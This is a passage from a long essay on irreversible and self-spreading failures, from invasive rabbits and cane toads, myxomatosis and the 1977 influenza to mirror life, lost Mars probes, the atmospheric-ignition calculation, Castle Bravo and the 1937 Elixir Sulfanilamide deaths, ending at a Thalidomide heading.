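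Most of the damage to the victims is permanent. Children who lost IQ points to lead did not regain them when their blood lead levels fell, and people will keep developing skin cancers from extra ultraviolet light they received decades ago. Lead does not break down, so it stays in the soil beside old roads, where wind and traffic stir it up. Researchers who analysed London's air two decades after Britain's ban found that up to 40% of the lead in airborne particles still came from leaded petrol.

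## Released organisms and viruses: failures that copy themselves

Lead and CFCs last for decades, but the amount in the environment stops growing once people stop releasing them. Rabbits, toads and viruses reproduce, so a single release can keep spreading even if people recognize the mistake within a week. Some of these releases have proved permanent across a whole continent. People have reversed others, including some that spread very fast.

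### How the window for recall closes

A released population grows if each parent leaves, on average, more than one offspring that survives to breed, and it dies out by itself if that average stays below one.

Suppose someone releases 24 rabbits and the population triples every year. To stop it growing, trappers must remove two rabbits each year for every rabbit alive at the start of that year.

| Years after release | Rabbits | Removals a year needed to stop growth |
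|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 48 |
| 2 | 216 | 432 |
| 4 | 1,944 | 3,888 |
| 6 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| 8 | 157,000 | 315,000 |
| 10 | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |

A team that can remove 1,000 rabbits a year will wipe them out if it starts after two years. After three years it is too late, because there are 648 rabbits and they breed faster than the team can remove them. A team ten times as large could start only two years later than the first team and still wipe them out.

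Real populations grow exponentially only for a short time. In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and within three decades their descendants had spread across Europe. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* describes how the radius of their range grew by about the same distance each year, so the area grew with the square of time. This is slower than exponential growth, but by that stage removal is usually far too expensive.

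Many releases also fail to produce a lasting population. The same paper cites worldwide data on 1,466 bird introductions, of which 744 (51%) failed in this way. A small group can die out through bad luck or because the place does not suit it. One release may be enough, but people have been bad at predicting which releases will establish a population.

### Rabbits and cane toads in Australia

European settlers brought domestic rabbits to Australia in 1788, but for seventy years these spread only locally. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria released a small group of wild rabbits from England so that he could hunt them. According to *Rooting Out Invasive Species*, there were millions within a decade, because the mild winters let them breed all year. They ate native plants that grow slowly in a dry climate, and the soil eroded. By 1930 there were an estimated three billion, according to *The current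 status and future directions of myxoma virus*.

Nothing in seventy years of experience with rabbits had indicated this. That experience, like the 737's long record before the MAX, involved something that looked similar but differed in an important way.

The most effective remedy for Australia's rabbits was myxoma virus, which also copies itself. It causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal to European rabbits, and mosquitoes carry it between them. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* traces the idea of using it in Australia back to 1918. Scientists tested in the 1930s whether it would harm other species, but the virus died out in their first field releases, in dry country without mosquitoes. After new trials in the wetter Murray Valley, it spread across much of south-eastern Australia from December 1950 and killed most of the rabbits it reached. Then the rabbits evolved resistance and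 milder strains of the virus took over, so rabbits are still a serious pest.

People brought cane toads to Australia on purpose too. Sugar growers in Puerto Rico had imported these large, poisonous toads to eat insects. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* recounts that growers moved 150 of them to Hawaii in 1932, and that 101 of their descendants went to Queensland in 1935, where people released thousands of the offspring along the coast. The toads did little to control the beetles that were damaging the cane.

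A female cane toad can lay 30,000 eggs at a time. Only two need to survive and breed to replace their parents, and if four do, the population doubles every generation. Destroying 99% of the eggs would still leave 300. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that after eighty years the toads occupied more than 1.2 million square kilometres, about five times the area of the United Kingdom. They now number in the hundreds of millions, and native predators often die from eating them.

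The toads also became faster at spreading. The fastest movers reach the edge of the range first and breed with each other there, so their offspring tend to be faster still. The front has sped up to as much as 55 kilometres a year. In Hawaii the toads hardly move, so a careful study of the Hawaiian release would have given Australians a badly wrong forecast.

### Two rabbits on a French estate

In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French physician, infected two rabbits with myxoma virus on his estate at Maillebois, west of Paris. He wanted to rid the estate of rabbits and expected its wall to contain the disease. It got out, and efforts to stop it failed. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* puts the loss of rabbits in France and England at more than 90%. A common estimate for Britain alone is 99%.

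Many farmers were delighted, and some in Britain moved sick rabbits around to spread the disease. A French court fined Armand-Delille in 1955, and the next year admirers gave him a medal. Recall would have been very hard anyway, and it also lacked one of the six conditions, because many of the people best placed to stop the virus wanted it to spread. The losses fell on hunters and on predators such as the Iberian lynx, which depends on rabbits for food. Rabbit numbers later recovered in part, but the virus still circulates.

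### The influenza virus that came back in 1977

The H1N1 type of influenza disappeared from humans in 1957, when another type replaced it. It reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union by November, and soon spread around the world. Most of the people who fell ill were under about 25 and had never been exposed to H1N1. The illness was generally mild, and estimates of deaths vary widely.

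*The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* explains that the genes of the 1977 influenza virus were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, and twenty years of spread among people or animals should have left many changes, so someone had almost certainly kept the virus in a freezer.

How it got out is much less clear. The two main possibilities are that it accidentally infected a laboratory worker, or that it spread from volunteers who were given it in a trial of a live vaccine, which uses a weakened virus. Many, but not all, of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, as weakened vaccine strains often do. A warning from the previous year also makes a vaccine trial somewhat more plausible. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recalls that in April 1976, experts at a World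 Health Organization (WHO) meeting urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from a different H1N1 strain, because they had heard that researchers outside Western Europe planned to test some.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental release during laboratory work as established fact. That seems too strong, because nobody has identified the laboratory or the trial, and *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* still calls the theories unconfirmed. Small genetic differences between samples suggest the virus had been spreading for about a year before anyone detected it, so even the country of origin is hard to determine.

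A year is far too long. If each case of influenza infects 1.5 other people and each round of infection takes three days, one case leads to about 130 new cases per round after five weeks and about 650,000 per round after a hundred days. Earlier pandemic strains had replaced the strain before them, but this H1N1 strain circulated alongside the dominant type, H3N2. Its descendants infected people every year until another H1N1 virus displaced them in 2009.

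### Releases that people reversed

The largest successful removal of a released animal took place in Brazil. In early 1930 a ship, probably French, carried African malaria mosquitoes from Dakar to the port of Natal. Everyone at the time identified them as *Anopheles gambiae*, but genetic tests on museum specimens later suggested they were a close relative. *Tackling the unfolding Anopheles stephensi crisis in Africa* reports that the entomologist Raymond Shannon found larvae in a pool within about three weeks and raised the alarm. The authorities gave priority to yellow fever. By the time a severe malaria epidemic broke out in 1938, the mosquito had spread over 54,000 square kilometres.

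Fred Soper of the Rockefeller Foundation took charge of the response in 1939, with the backing of Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas. The first results were poor because the work began at the start of the rainy season. That year the service treated 114,000 people for malaria. By July it had a staff of 2,000. According to *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil*, this later grew to some 4,000 guards and 70 physicians. The staff mapped the whole infested area, fumigated vehicles on the roads leading out, and kept a ten-mile strip around it free of mosquitoes. Inside the area they mostly treated breeding pools with Paris Green, an arsenic compound that kills larvae, but also sprayed some houses. *The importance of vector control* dates the elimination to 1942.

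So the mosquito could still be removed after eight years, though this cost much more than treating the pools around Natal in 1930 would have. The region was dry, and its long dry season limited the number of places where the mosquito could breed. Soper could also take over an existing organisation for fighting yellow fever.

The virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, escaped from laboratories several times after the 2003 epidemic ended. Researchers in Singapore and Taipei caught it in separate accidents late that year and infected nobody else. In Beijing in the spring of 2004, two laboratory workers fell ill and the infection spread to seven more people. One of the seven, the mother of a laboratory worker, died. Health officials took about a month to recognise the outbreak, but then traced and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and it stopped. People with SARS usually pass it on only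 when they are already quite ill, so finding and isolating the sick is enough to push new infections below one per case. This works much less well for influenza, because people can spread it before they know they have it.

Timing helped even more in 2005, when a supplier mistakenly sent H2N2 influenza, a type that had not circulated since 1968, to laboratories in 18 countries in routine test kits. In April, WHO and the American health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and they could handle this as an ordinary product recall because the virus was still in tubes.

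The Morris worm copied itself much faster than any of these. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread from computer to computer across the internet. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they became too slow to use. The common estimate that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online was a guess. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day, and most sites had removed it within days.

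Administrators could unplug a machine, restart it to clear the worm from memory, and close the security holes. Every copy was the same, so the same fixes worked everywhere, whereas rabbits, toads and viruses change as they spread. The internet was also small, and skilled people looked after most of it. Recall is harder when nobody responsible controls the machines, as would be the case for many copies of an AI model's weights. Conficker, a worm from 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers ten years later, even though a fix was available before it appeared.

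Whether people can remove something that copies itself depends less on how fast it spreads than on whether they can find almost every copy, or every place where it breeds, and have the authority to act there. The worm spread in hours and people removed it, while the toads have spread across a continent much more slowly and nobody can remove them. Soper's inspectors could enter private property, and Beijing could order people into quarantine. Nobody can treat every wetland in northern Australia, and in 1977 nobody could have isolated millions of young people with mild influenza.

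### Mirror life

Some scientists now want to rule out the release of mirror bacteria before any exist. Many biological molecules can come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, and no laboratory is close to making one.

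In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared alongside a 299-page technical report. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first been sceptical of the danger.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. Experiments support this, since mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could plausibly grow outside a laboratory because enough of the nutrients there have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues therefore could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems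 and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They also considered how people might respond. Doctors could develop new drugs, and breeders might produce resistant crops, but nobody could protect wild plants and animals across the planet. Biologists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, a safeguard similar to those used in early recombinant DNA work. But evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard, and someone else could leave it out. If the warning is right, a mirror bacterium would spread as the cane toad did, but in far more habitats and with far fewer natural enemies.

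Critics dispute several of these steps. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says he thinks mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and would not survive well. In the arithmetic above, that means fewer than one surviving offspring per parent. He may be right about most strains and most places, since about half of all bird introductions failed. But the warning would be borne out if just one strain succeeded somewhere and then adapted. Early failures would be weak evidence against that, as the seventy years of tame rabbits show.

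The immune system may also do better than the warning suggests. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that the anthrax bacterium has a coat made of right-handed amino acids, and that a vaccine based on this material produces antibodies. The paper still describes relying on this kind of response as probably not ideal. Researchers could test much of this with mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

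Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, gave the fullest objection in *Nature* (Zhu, 2025). He argued that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment, and a cell contains hundreds to thousands of different components. He fears that restrictions would hold back useful mirror-molecule drugs, which last longer in the body. He wrote that banning such work now would be like banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

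That comparison is weak, because an electrical accident is local and someone can switch off the current. Zhu's practical proposal is better. He would make the first ordinary living cell built from separate parts the checkpoint for new rules, since a mirror cell would be much harder to make. This depends on governments acting in time. They took thirteen years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and they had already seen an ozone hole by then.

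Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on mirror drugs or on most research into synthetic cells, and Zhu accepts that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment. The two sides disagree mainly about when to set limits and about the research that falls between these two points. The most contested step is building a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in cells. Zhu has been working towards a simplified one since 2016 because it could speed up drug discovery, but some scientists think nobody should build one.

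Both sides have interests at stake, but those interests are not evidence of how a mirror bacterium would behave. Restrictions could affect Zhu's research. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that much of the recent campaigning about the risk has links to philanthropies concerned with existential threats.

Scientists have mostly chosen restraint so far. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the *Science* warning's authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the warning and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie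 Endowment (2025). Opinion is not unanimous, though. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a speaker who presented the benefits of making mirror life, including estimates of its economic value.

Official bodies have been more cautious about imposing rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) described catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few, but did not call for a ban. The US National Academies had held a workshop on the subject in September 2025. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record participants'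 views without seeking a consensus. One view was that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat is missing.

No moratorium was in force in February, when *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reviewed these decisions. In November the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), a basic introduction for officials who might be new to the subject. It estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

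## Space probes and the first nuclear bombs: undertakings with a single attempt

An agency that wants to explore Mars has to launch something, whereas people can avoid the risks of mirror bacteria by never making them. After launch, no engineer can reach the probe to replace a broken part. A failure is usually irreversible only for that project, since the agency can build another probe if it finds the money. Some of the physicists working on the first nuclear bombs wondered whether one explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which would have been a much worse failure, and they had to answer that by calculation.

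### How often first attempts fail

New types of rocket fail on their first flight nearly half the time. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, written after a German rocket fell into the sea off Norway in March 2025, counts 18 failures in 40 first flights since 2010. It also counts 7 failures in 26 second flights and 1 in 18 third flights. The failure rate drops partly because builders learn from earlier flights and partly because those who run out of money after one crash never reach a second flight. At least four of the 18 rockets that failed on their first flight never flew again.

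Older rockets did about as badly. After SpaceX's Falcon 1 crashed on its first flight in 2006, The Space Review looked at the first orbital launch attempt of each rocket family and counted 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures.

Experienced builders do far better. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) examines American developers with at least five earlier successful launches. Their new rockets failed on 15 of 151 first and second flights, or about 10%. But the paper counts a rocket as new even if it only had a different engine or upper stage, so many of these were modest changes to old designs. The figures cannot separate how much of the gap comes from experienced people and how much from familiar hardware.

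Cross and Vesely also found that standard risk calculations greatly underestimated early failure rates, because they describe a mature rocket from which engineers have already removed the worst faults. For an imaginary two-stage rocket, Cross and Vesely estimate a 13% chance of failure on the first flight and 1.3% after ten flights without a failure.

Mars missions have a worse reputation than rockets. NASA's *A Chronology of Mars Exploration* begins with five Soviet failures in a row, from 1960 to 1962. In the table, a mission is a partial success if one main part worked and another did not, as when an orbiter arrived safely but its lander crashed, or if the spacecraft returned some data but missed its main goal. The table excludes two missions that were still on their way in late 2026.

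| Launched | Missions | Full success | Partial success | Failure | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 25% |
| 1970s | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 36% |
| 1980s | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1990s | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 29% |
| 2000s | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| 2010s | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 2020s | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Before 2000, 9 of 32 Mars missions fully succeeded, and 12 of 15 have since then. Part of this improvement has little to do with Mars, because 11 of the 18 outright failures happened during launch or in Earth orbit. Three of the five spacecraft that left Earth properly in the 1960s succeeded. Rockets fly much more often than Mars probes do, so engineers had many more chances to fix them.

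Agencies also avoided relying on a single attempt by building spacecraft in pairs. In November 1964 the cover that protected Mariner 3 during launch failed to come off. Engineers made a new cover, and 23 days later they launched the identical Mariner 4, which took the first close pictures of Mars.

### Viking 1

The Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars in July 1976. According to The Planetary Society's *Viking 1 and 2, NASA’s first Mars landers*, NASA had planned for 90 days of work and got more than six years. Controllers could send the lander new software to correct faults that nobody had foreseen before launch, but they lost the lander during one such update.

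Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that by January 1982 three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Specialists advised discharging them to a set voltage instead of for a fixed time, and on 19 November a station in Australia sent the new instructions. The lander's next transmission never arrived. The new battery settings had overwritten the main antenna's pointing directions in the lander's memory, so the lander was using battery settings to aim the antenna.

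Viking 1 had started with two receivers, but one had already failed. The main antenna needed correcting, but the remaining receiver worked only through that antenna, so every correction from Earth had to pass through it.

Earlier that year, engineers had installed a backup that would make the lander transmit by itself if it received no commands for about two months. This guarded against a broken receiver, but the signal would still leave through the same antenna. Like the diesel generators at Fukushima, the backup depended on something that the original failure had also disabled.

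Controllers first suspected a tripped switch, and took a week to discover the overwritten memory. They then used an old simulator to work out where the antenna was probably pointing, and sent high-power commands timed for when it might point toward Earth. By then only a small staff remained, loading commands by hand. On three passes they left out a required sequence, which made those commands useless. NASA ended the mission in March 1983. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a statement from the laboratory that ran the mission, mentions plans to listen once more in May.

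NASA's *Viking 1* gives 11 November as the date of the faulty command. Mudgway's date is probably right, because it comes from a log of the recovery effort published within months.

NASA lost the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor in a very similar way in November 2006, after ten years in space. According to Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure*, a mistake in a software update that June set off events that eventually drained its batteries. Staff had followed the standard procedures, but these were not good enough to catch the mistake.

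Remote updates are still useful. The main antenna of the Jupiter probe Galileo never opened fully, and *Mishaps in Space* describes how controllers reprogrammed the probe's computer so that it could still send back pictures. But an update can also break the equipment that receives updates, and then controllers can no longer repair the probe.

### Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 to map the planet from orbit. It was a new spacecraft made largely from old designs. To save money, NASA had asked a manufacturer of Earth-orbiting satellites for a modified version of its existing spacecraft.

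On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, the spacecraft began to pressurise its fuel tanks, which involved firing small explosive charges to open valves. Controllers worried that the shock might damage the radio transmitter, so they had programmed it to switch off for ten minutes, and they never received another signal.

The inquiry therefore had no wreckage or data to examine. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how investigators began with about 60 possible failures. They ruled out failures that could not have silenced the spacecraft within those few minutes, failures from which it could have recovered, and random faults, which were unlikely to occur at just that moment after eleven uneventful months.

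They concluded that the most probable cause was a leak in the propulsion system. The engine burned two liquids that ignite on contact. During the long flight, small amounts of one had probably seeped through valves into tubing where it did not belong. When the system came under pressure, the two liquids met and burst the tubing. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* adds that escaping gas and fuel would have set the spacecraft spinning. Its computer would then have entered an emergency mode and dropped the stored commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on.

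The board called this explanation supported but not proven, and could not exclude three others, such as a short circuit. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* reports that a separate internal inquiry reached the same general conclusions. (Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Viking 1 and Mars Observer as analogies for advanced AI in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which wrongly has Viking's antenna pointing at an orbiter and Mars Observer exploding when its engine restarted.)

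The board also criticised NASA for relying too much on inherited hardware. Engineers had changed many systems so extensively that the hardware's good record no longer applied. Other systems were unchanged but had never been used on a three-year interplanetary mission. The board found no direct link between these wider weaknesses and the loss, but it judged the barriers between the two propellants unsuitable for an interplanetary flight, so inherited design plausibly contributed. People made much the same mistake in trusting the 737's long record before the MAX crashes.

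The board recommended continuing to receive data during critical events, but NASA did not do so consistently. Six years later, Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent, and it too was sending nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reports that the design left out this transmission to save money, so investigators could find only a probable cause. Europe's Schiaparelli lander crashed in 2016, but it transmitted for most of its descent, and engineers worked out what had gone wrong.

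### The first Moon landing

Apollo 11 landed two people on the Moon in July 1969, at the first attempt. By then NASA had practised almost every part of the mission separately.

Robotic probes went to the Moon before astronauts did. The first six Ranger probes failed, and in 1966 Surveyor 1 showed that the surface would support a lander. The Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 taught astronauts to dock two spacecraft in orbit. Apollo 8 flew around the Moon, Apollo 9 tested the lunar lander near Earth, and Apollo 10 took it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. The steps still new to Apollo 11 were the final descent, the work on the surface and the take-off.

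These stages produced failures early enough for engineers to learn from them. On its second test flight, in April 1968, the Saturn V rocket shook violently and lost two engines, with no crew on board. Engineers found the causes, and the next Saturn V carried Apollo 8. Earlier, in January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad because they could not open the hatch. NASA redesigned the capsule and did not fly astronauts in it until 21 months after the fire.

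Simulations helped too. About two weeks before the landing, instructors gave mission control an unfamiliar computer alarm, and the controllers wrongly called off the simulated landing. They then listed every such alarm and what to do about it. During the real descent the computer raised several alarms of the same kind, and a controller who had studied the list told the crew to continue.

Engineers duplicated equipment where possible. The engine that lifted the astronauts off the Moon had no backup, so its designers kept it simple. It had no pumps, and its propellants ignited on contact, so it needed no ignition system. *Mishaps in Space* reports that Apollo flight controllers asked "How does it fail?" when companies were selling them equipment.

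Six of the seven Apollo crews sent to land on the Moon did so. The other, Apollo 13's, survived an explosion by using the lander as a lifeboat. According to later accounts, General Electric calculated early in the programme that a successful landing and return had a less than 5% chance, so calculations can be far too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Apollo had cost about $26 billion by 1973, or roughly $257 billion in 2020 dollars, and few projects could afford so many rehearsals.

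### The James Webb telescope

The Hubble telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror, and three years later astronauts fitted optics to correct it. Astronauts could not make such a repair to the James Webb Space Telescope, which operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth.

The Webb space telescope was too big for its rocket, so it was folded for launch and opened in space over two weeks. Its designers counted 344 single points of failure, parts with no backup whose failure could ruin the mission. If each had a 99% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of all 344 working would have been 0.99^344, or about 3%. For a 90% chance that all of them would work, each could fail no more than about once in 3,300 attempts.

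Engineers could launch the James Webb Space Telescope only once, so they tested its parts repeatedly on the ground. They cooled the mirrors and instruments to working temperature in a giant vacuum chamber for about three months, and practised opening the sunshield, a five-layer screen the size of a tennis court. In 2018, screws and washers came loose from the sunshield cover during a test that simulated launch noise, a failure that might have ended the mission if it had happened in space.

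Webb also benefited from iteration on other machines. Its makers tested the mirror by more than one method because Hubble's makers had relied on a single instrument, which was faulty. Webb launched in December 2021 on an Ariane 5, a type of rocket that had flown more than a hundred times since the first one exploded in 1996 because of leftover code.

The James Webb Space Telescope worked, but it launched 14 years late and cost roughly ten times as much as planned. In the late 1990s, NASA had expected to spend about $1 billion and launch it in 2007. Much of the delay and extra cost came from inventing new technology and from poor planning, but the need to get everything right before launch made each mistake expensive. Astronomers and engineers might have learned more from a series of cheaper telescopes launched more often, though none of these smaller telescopes could have seen as far.

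### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before testing the first nuclear bomb, its designers had to consider whether the explosion could kill everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a fission bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air until it fused as well. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen, and the Manhattan Project went ahead, exploding the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The greatest danger from nuclear weapons has since been war, and there have been several near misses.

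The fullest account of the argument is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin and finished only in August 1946. The report compares how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei heat the air with how fast the air loses energy through radiation. Fast electrons in the hot air emit this radiation, and most of it escapes. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

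Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate that they thought was far too high. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, reached its minimum of 1.6 at about 100 billion degrees. At temperatures that extreme, collisions between electrons and light would also remove more energy than the basic calculation allowed for. A fission bomb reaches about 100 million degrees, where the safety factor is much larger.

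Replacing the unknown number with a deliberately pessimistic one is a good way to reason from ignorance, because it leaves less room for an unpleasant surprise. Still, the three physicists knew they might have missed some other way for the air to burn, and they ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, physicists at Oak Ridge built a machine to measure the nitrogen reaction directly.

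### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the atom splits and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this reaction and assumed that lithium-7, about 60% of the lithium, would do almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, and each split produced tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium led to more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

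Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands more than 100 kilometres away, and American forces took two to three days to evacuate them. The ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The people of Rongelap returned in 1957 and left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination.

For the bomb's designers, Bravo was an ordinary iteration, but its fallout harmed the islanders. The designers learned about lithium-7 within weeks, and later weapons could use cheaper lithium.

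Both calculations depended on how often certain nuclei react. LA-602 replaced an unknown rate with an exaggerated one, while the Bravo designers left out a reaction they thought unimportant. An error as large as Bravo's would have exceeded LA-602's margin of 1.6, but only at temperatures about a thousand times higher than those in the bomb. The physicists of 1945 were probably right. But Bravo shows that equally capable people in the same field, less than ten years later, could be wrong by a factor of two and a half about something they thought they understood.

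### How certain a calculated risk can be

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. An expert who calculates the risk is really giving P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that everyone else cares about is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

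Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Calculating the reported figure more precisely would make almost no difference to the total risk.

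The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospitals, where mistakes can kill, get 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

Ord and colleagues also say that an argument can fail in its underlying theory, in the model built from that theory, or in its arithmetic. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, since the physics was sound but the designers had left out a reaction. The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 was a failure of arithmetic, which NASA traced to ground software that did not use metric units. The error built up over nine months, and the spacecraft reached Mars about 170 kilometres too low.

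The same formula applies to Westinghouse's estimate for the AP1000 reactor of one core-damage accident per two million reactor-years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong and that the reactor would then only match the historical record of roughly one accident per 4,000 reactor-years. The overall risk becomes about one accident per 330,000 reactor-years, six times Westinghouse's figure, and more than 80% of that risk comes from the possible mistake.

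When the calculated risk is moderate, the true risk could be either lower or higher. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower.

A harder problem is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and most retracted papers were never about catastrophes. If that probability is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the flaw hardly matters. The formula therefore cannot give a trustworthy estimate of the risk. It is more useful for showing the limits of what a calculation can establish, even when the calculation concludes that a disaster is impossible.

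Physicists faced this problem again with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for such a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

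A second argument is much more useful if it does not share a weakness with the first. For the collider, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Critics replied that black holes from cosmic rays would move so fast that they would pass straight through the Earth, while some from the collider might stay. Mangano and a colleague then looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. Astronomers can see that many of these stars have survived for a very long time.

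## Drug trials and recombinant DNA: making the first failures small

A space agency has to risk the whole probe every time, but drug makers and geneticists can choose how much to risk at first. They can give a new drug to eight people before they sell it to millions, or grow an altered bacterium in a sealed room before anyone uses it in a factory. In this approach, staged exposure, each trial is larger than the last, and nobody moves on until the results are good enough. Some AI developers also release new models this way. Drug regulators adopted staged exposure after two disasters, while geneticists adopted it before they had had any accident.

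### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, already had a good safety record as a tablet and a powder. That June a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported that customers wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist then found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Staff checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested it on an animal or looked up the published reports that diethylene glycol damages the kidneys.

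More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The American Medical Association heard about the first deaths on 11 October, roughly a month after sales began, and its laboratory identified the poison. The company had recalled the product by telegram without saying that it could kill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, insisted on a stronger message and sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to search for the remaining bottles. One of them found a bottle on a fresh grave, where the dead man's family had left it with his other medicines.

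They recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. If people had drunk all 240 gallons and died at the same rate, the elixir would have killed about 4,000.

The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. The label was false because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it had none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to act. A bill to replace the old law had been stalled in Congress for five years, and the deaths helped it pass in June 1938. The new law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But as Junod explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a company could start selling if it had not heard from the FDA within 60 days.

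### Thalidomide

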